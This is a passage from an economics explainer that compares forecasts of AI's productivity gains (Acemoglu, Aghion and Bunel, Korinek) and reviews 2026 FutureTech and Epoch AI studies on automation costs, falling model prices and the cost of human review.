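Aghion and Bunel's other inputs are higher too. They put exposure at 60%, from a study that rates the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks, and labour savings at 40%, because they include an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had set aside as too narrow. They estimate that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. As a separate check, they compare AI with earlier technologies. It would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electricity in 1920s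 Europe, and 0.8 if it matched computers in the United States around 2000. This check doesn't use the 23%, but it assumes that AI will be as important as electricity or computers, which is much of what the forecasts are meant to find out.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations and includes a calculator where readers can enter their own values. It now also includes scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, whose inputs are defined slightly differently.

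| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% / 30% / 50% |
| Part of that share where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% / 40% / 60% |
| Savings where they use it | 27% | 40% | 26% / 36% / 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% / 3.1% / 13.4% in six years |

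(Korinek and colleagues state the savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

The tenfold gap comes more from disagreement about which tasks AI can affect than about which of them are worth automating. If 50% of the tasks AI can affect were worth automating, instead of 23%, and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, his estimated gain would rise from 0.66% to 1.4%. Raising the share of tasks AI can affect from 20% to 60% would, on its own, increase the gain to 2%. The forecasts also differ in speed. Even in the modest scenario, AI is used for 4% of tasks by 2030, close to the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected to take ten years.

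The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks the problem goes beyond the inputs. He accepts the multiplication as a reasonable start, but finds it strange to assume that exposure scores and experiments from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years. He points out that few exposure lists from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing. The same objection applies to the 23% figure, which assumes the vision models and engineering methods of the early 2020s.

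Tabarrok mainly objects that the formula counts only savings on work that people do now. It leaves out new products, faster science, and improvements to work that machines already do. He says improvements of this last kind drove much of the growth of the second industrial revolution. Acemoglu writes that the gains from new tasks could exceed the savings on existing ones. That makes it hard to defend 0.66% as an upper bound on AI's effect on productivity, although it could still be an upper bound on the savings that Acemoglu counts.

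The combined effect of the omissions is harder to estimate. Korinek and colleagues do include faster research, and find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work that AI does not speed up. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways research and automation could accelerate each other.

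## The 2026 studies and the effect of general-purpose models

The 23% figure applies to custom systems that each firm builds for one task. A firm can now rent a general-purpose foundation model that reads text and images, and start using it the same day. If the model can already do the task, the firm doesn't have to collect data or train anything, which removes much of the fixed cost that kept small firms from automating.

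In 2024, Svanberg and her four co-authors expected foundation models to replace only some specialised systems, because many tasks depend on private data that general models weren't trained on and because progress in general models might slow. Two years of rapid progress have since weakened the second reason, but the first doesn't depend on how fast the models improve.

### The last mile

Members of the team developed this case in their Brookings article. They argue that AI can spread through the economy only if a few general systems are turned into many specialised ones, and that this "last mile" of customisation is expensive. Their evidence is computer vision, where firms still have to adapt off-the-shelf general models. High customisation costs favour the few firms that already build their own software. The article cites Bessen and Wang's finding that 250 firms accounted for 85% of US private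 spending on software developed in-house from 2009 to 2018.

Results for computer vision may not apply well to newer models, though. A conventional image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, so adding a category means training it on new examples. A model that takes instructions in words can sometimes handle a new category from a description. The Brookings authors also reason that almost any level of performance is available at some price, so a better model is in effect a cheaper one. By that logic, a model that needs no fine-tuning for a task reduces the cost of the last mile.

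### Automating part of a task

All the authors of the 2024 paper except Svanberg returned to vision tasks in March 2026, with three new colleagues. In the 2024 model, a firm either replaced its workers on a task or changed nothing. Li and colleagues let the firm choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for whatever the system cannot settle. The firm picks the accuracy *a* that minimises

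cost = labour cost × [1 − *δ* × *r*(*a*)] + *κ*(*a*)

Here *δ* is the share of the task that is visual, *r* is the share of the visual work that the system saves, and *κ* is the cost of the system. Automation is full if *r* equals 1 and partial if *r* is between 0 and 1.

To convert accuracy into saved labour, the team measures how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types, which takes three yes-or-no decisions. A system that narrows the choice to two types leaves one decision, so it has done two thirds of the work. In general,

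*r* = [*H*(task) − *H*(AI)] / [*H*(task) − *H*(required)]

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains before anyone looks at the image, after the system has processed it, and after a worker of normal accuracy has finished.

The formula is based on psychological experiments, many of which timed quick reactions, where people took longer to choose in proportion to the uncertainty they faced. A radiologist who gets a shortlist of two diagnoses may still have to study the whole scan. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. The formula may therefore overstate how much partial automation saves.

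To estimate costs, the team fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations that varied the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. On a task with two categories, a small model trained on 25,000 images would save 80% of the visual work. With four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times as large, the saving rises only to 91%. On a task with 500 categories, the same increases raise the saving from 35% to 75%. Because each further gain costs more than the last while the value of a saved hour stays the same, a firm often does best to stop short of full automation.

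Li and colleagues applied the model to the 420 vision tasks from the 2024 project. They took the required accuracy from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves, how many categories each judgement has and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers checked the estimates.

If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for the visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If all the firms in an industry group share a system, the figure rises to 96.7%, and with one system for the whole economy, to 99.6%. Like the 88% in the 2024 paper, this is an upper limit. Even then, vision systems would replace less than 4% of all US labour compensation.

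The team concludes that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a step towards full automation. Their figures support this only if firms keep building systems separately. In the economy-wide case, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Even where an industry group chooses partial automation, the system does 93% of the visual work on average. The exceptions are tasks with very many categories. Zoologists, who may have to tell 250 species apart, could hand over less than half of their visual work. Airport security screeners, who mostly look for a few kinds of object, could hand over nearly all of their visual work, which takes up 24% of their time.

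### Why 11% and not 23%

An extra option can only help a firm, so allowing partial automation should have raised the 23%. Li and colleagues do not compare the two figures, but several changes in their method make automation look more expensive:

- They count only the visual part of each task as a saving. A firm therefore has a smaller wage bill to set against the same engineering team.
- They assume a separate system for each judgement within a task. Inspecting a truck takes about 20, each with its own data and training. If drivers get 8% of inspections wrong, each of the 20 systems may be wrong only 0.4% of the time.
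- They take the required accuracy from workers' typical error rate, while the 2024 paper used the worst acceptable one. The newer standard is stricter.
- They assume that firms renew the data and retrain six times a year instead of once.
- They restate the engineering costs in 2024 dollars, which raises them by about a fifth, to $3.5 million over five years. More recent wages offset part of this.

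One change has the opposite effect. The new model gives each firm its industry's usual mix of occupations. The 2024 model spread workers evenly across occupations, which made the workforce for each task look too small.

The drop to 11% is therefore not evidence that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The 2.4% for full automation also can't be compared directly with the 23%, because it excludes tasks where full automation would be cost-effective but partial automation would be more so.

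The economy-wide figure, by contrast, rose from 88% to 99.6%. Partial automation cannot explain this, since full automation alone reaches 95.8%. The likely reason is the new estimate of how accuracy depends on data, which replaced a formula under which the most demanding tasks needed billions of images. If so, engineering is now the main obstacle in the model.

Neither figure covers a general-purpose model that a firm uses without customizing it. The largest model in the experiment had 88 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on tasks of reasonable complexity, but they exclude such models because they are studying systems trained for one narrow use.

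### General models on text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of text, is the closest FutureTech has come to testing general models across the economy. The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations of work by 41 language models. The nine authors include Li, Fleming and Thompson but not Svanberg.

The team used GPT-4 to find O\*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. For 6,648 of these, they wrote one or two concrete examples, and five models attempted each. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that.

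The title refers to two ways in which automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, models go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them within a short time. In a rising tide, they improve on short and long tasks together. The team found a rising tide, with success rates only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. Newer models improve by about the same amount at every length.

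Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks to the minimum standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

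Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. It could still be too low for current systems, because the newest models in the study are from 2025 and were tested only on single written answers of up to 700 words. The test therefore excluded much of what AI agents do, such as opening files, running software and correcting their own mistakes.

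The important result for Svanberg's question is that ready-made models did most of these tasks without fine-tuning. But the researchers put all the necessary information into each prompt. At work, somebody has to find that information or build a connection that lets the model find it, which Mertens and colleagues warn may be difficult and costly. They measure what the models can do but not what it would cost to deploy them, for which they refer readers to the 2024 paper.

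### The falling price of AI

The strongest evidence against a lasting cost barrier comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

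The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the quality-adjusted price fell by about 52%, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall. Zhu's adjusted rate changes considerably when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out.

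Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a finished task, which is what matters most to an employer. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the amount of text they process grew faster than its price fell. This is consistent with Roodman and Bye, because a customer who wants last year's performance can get it for much less, while one who always buys the best model may pay as much as before and get better work. The first case is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to automate a fixed task, provided the cheaper model is reliable enough.

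The 52% and 92% declines are both faster than the fastest scenario in the 2024 paper, in which costs fell 50% a year. But that scenario covered the cost of the whole system, while these declines are in the price of the model alone.

### What a firm would still pay for

Computing is such a small part of the cost of a custom system that cheaper computing alone makes little difference. A general model that needs no fine-tuning saves more, because the firm no longer has to collect and label images. The closest match in the 2024 paper is the bare-bones case, which resembles connecting a ready-made model to a firm's own operations. The estimated share worth automating in that case was 49%. Raising the share much further would require cheaper engineering, or suppliers that spread the cost of engineering over many customers.

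Li and colleagues' results depend heavily on how firms share engineering costs. In the 11% case, each firm pays the full $3.5 million for engineering, while in the 99.6% case all firms together pay it once. General models fall somewhere between these cases because their developers spread the cost of training over all customers, but each customer still has to connect the model to its own cameras, records and procedures. Where they fall depends on how much of the engineering each firm must repeat, which the study does not estimate.

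AI may reduce this cost too, since coding agents can do part of the engineering, but the agents also cost money. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. This could mean that agents are expensive, or that they have become good value and engineers use them for more work. To compare agents with staff, one would need to know the total cost of a finished piece of work done by agents, including failed attempts and review, and what people would be paid to do the same work.

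Checking can easily cost more than the model. Suppose a task takes a person 90 minutes, a model gets it right 70% of the time, and checking an answer takes 18 minutes. If the worker redoes every failure from scratch, the average task still takes 45 minutes of human time, even if the model is free. At a 90% success rate, it takes 27 minutes, most of it checking. To save more, the firm would have to check fewer answers or check them faster, and a lower price per token does not help with either. (The example is somewhat pessimistic, because a worker can often repair a failed answer.)

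### FutureTech's position in November 2026

The group emphasised different costs in its two statements from November 2026. MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* restates the fixed-cost argument that large firms will adopt AI first because models still need customising for most uses. The article is based on a study by Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, which builds the fixed cost of training into an economic theory of automation. Economists have usually compared only the cost of each additional unit of work, but in this theory a firm's willingness to replace labour with AI also depends on its scale. The study's numbers again come from fine-tuned computer vision, so they don't measure the fixed cost for a general-purpose model.

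In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a 2026 commentary for Fortune, Damian Saccocio and Thompson concede that fixed costs are a lower barrier for generative AI, because a firm can pay for a general model by usage and needs to spend much less at the start. They shift the argument to reliability, writing that the best models produce usable work about two thirds of the time, so firms must find out where they can trust AI and pay people to review or complete the rest. They say that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, and that for most tasks AI works with people rather than replacing them. They advise managers to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction.

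In the formula for the minimum viable scale, *n*\* = *F* / (*w* − *c*), a general model lowers the fixed cost *F*, but review raises *c*, the cost of each unit of work. A firm that does twice as much work needs twice as much review, so large firms lose much of their advantage.

A bakery needed about 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost of a custom system that automated its ingredient checks. If it could instead set up a general model for $50,000 over five years, and reviewing the model's output took half as long as the checks do now, it would save about $9,500 per baker over that time and need six bakers to break even. If review took as long as the checks, even the largest industrial bakery would save nothing.
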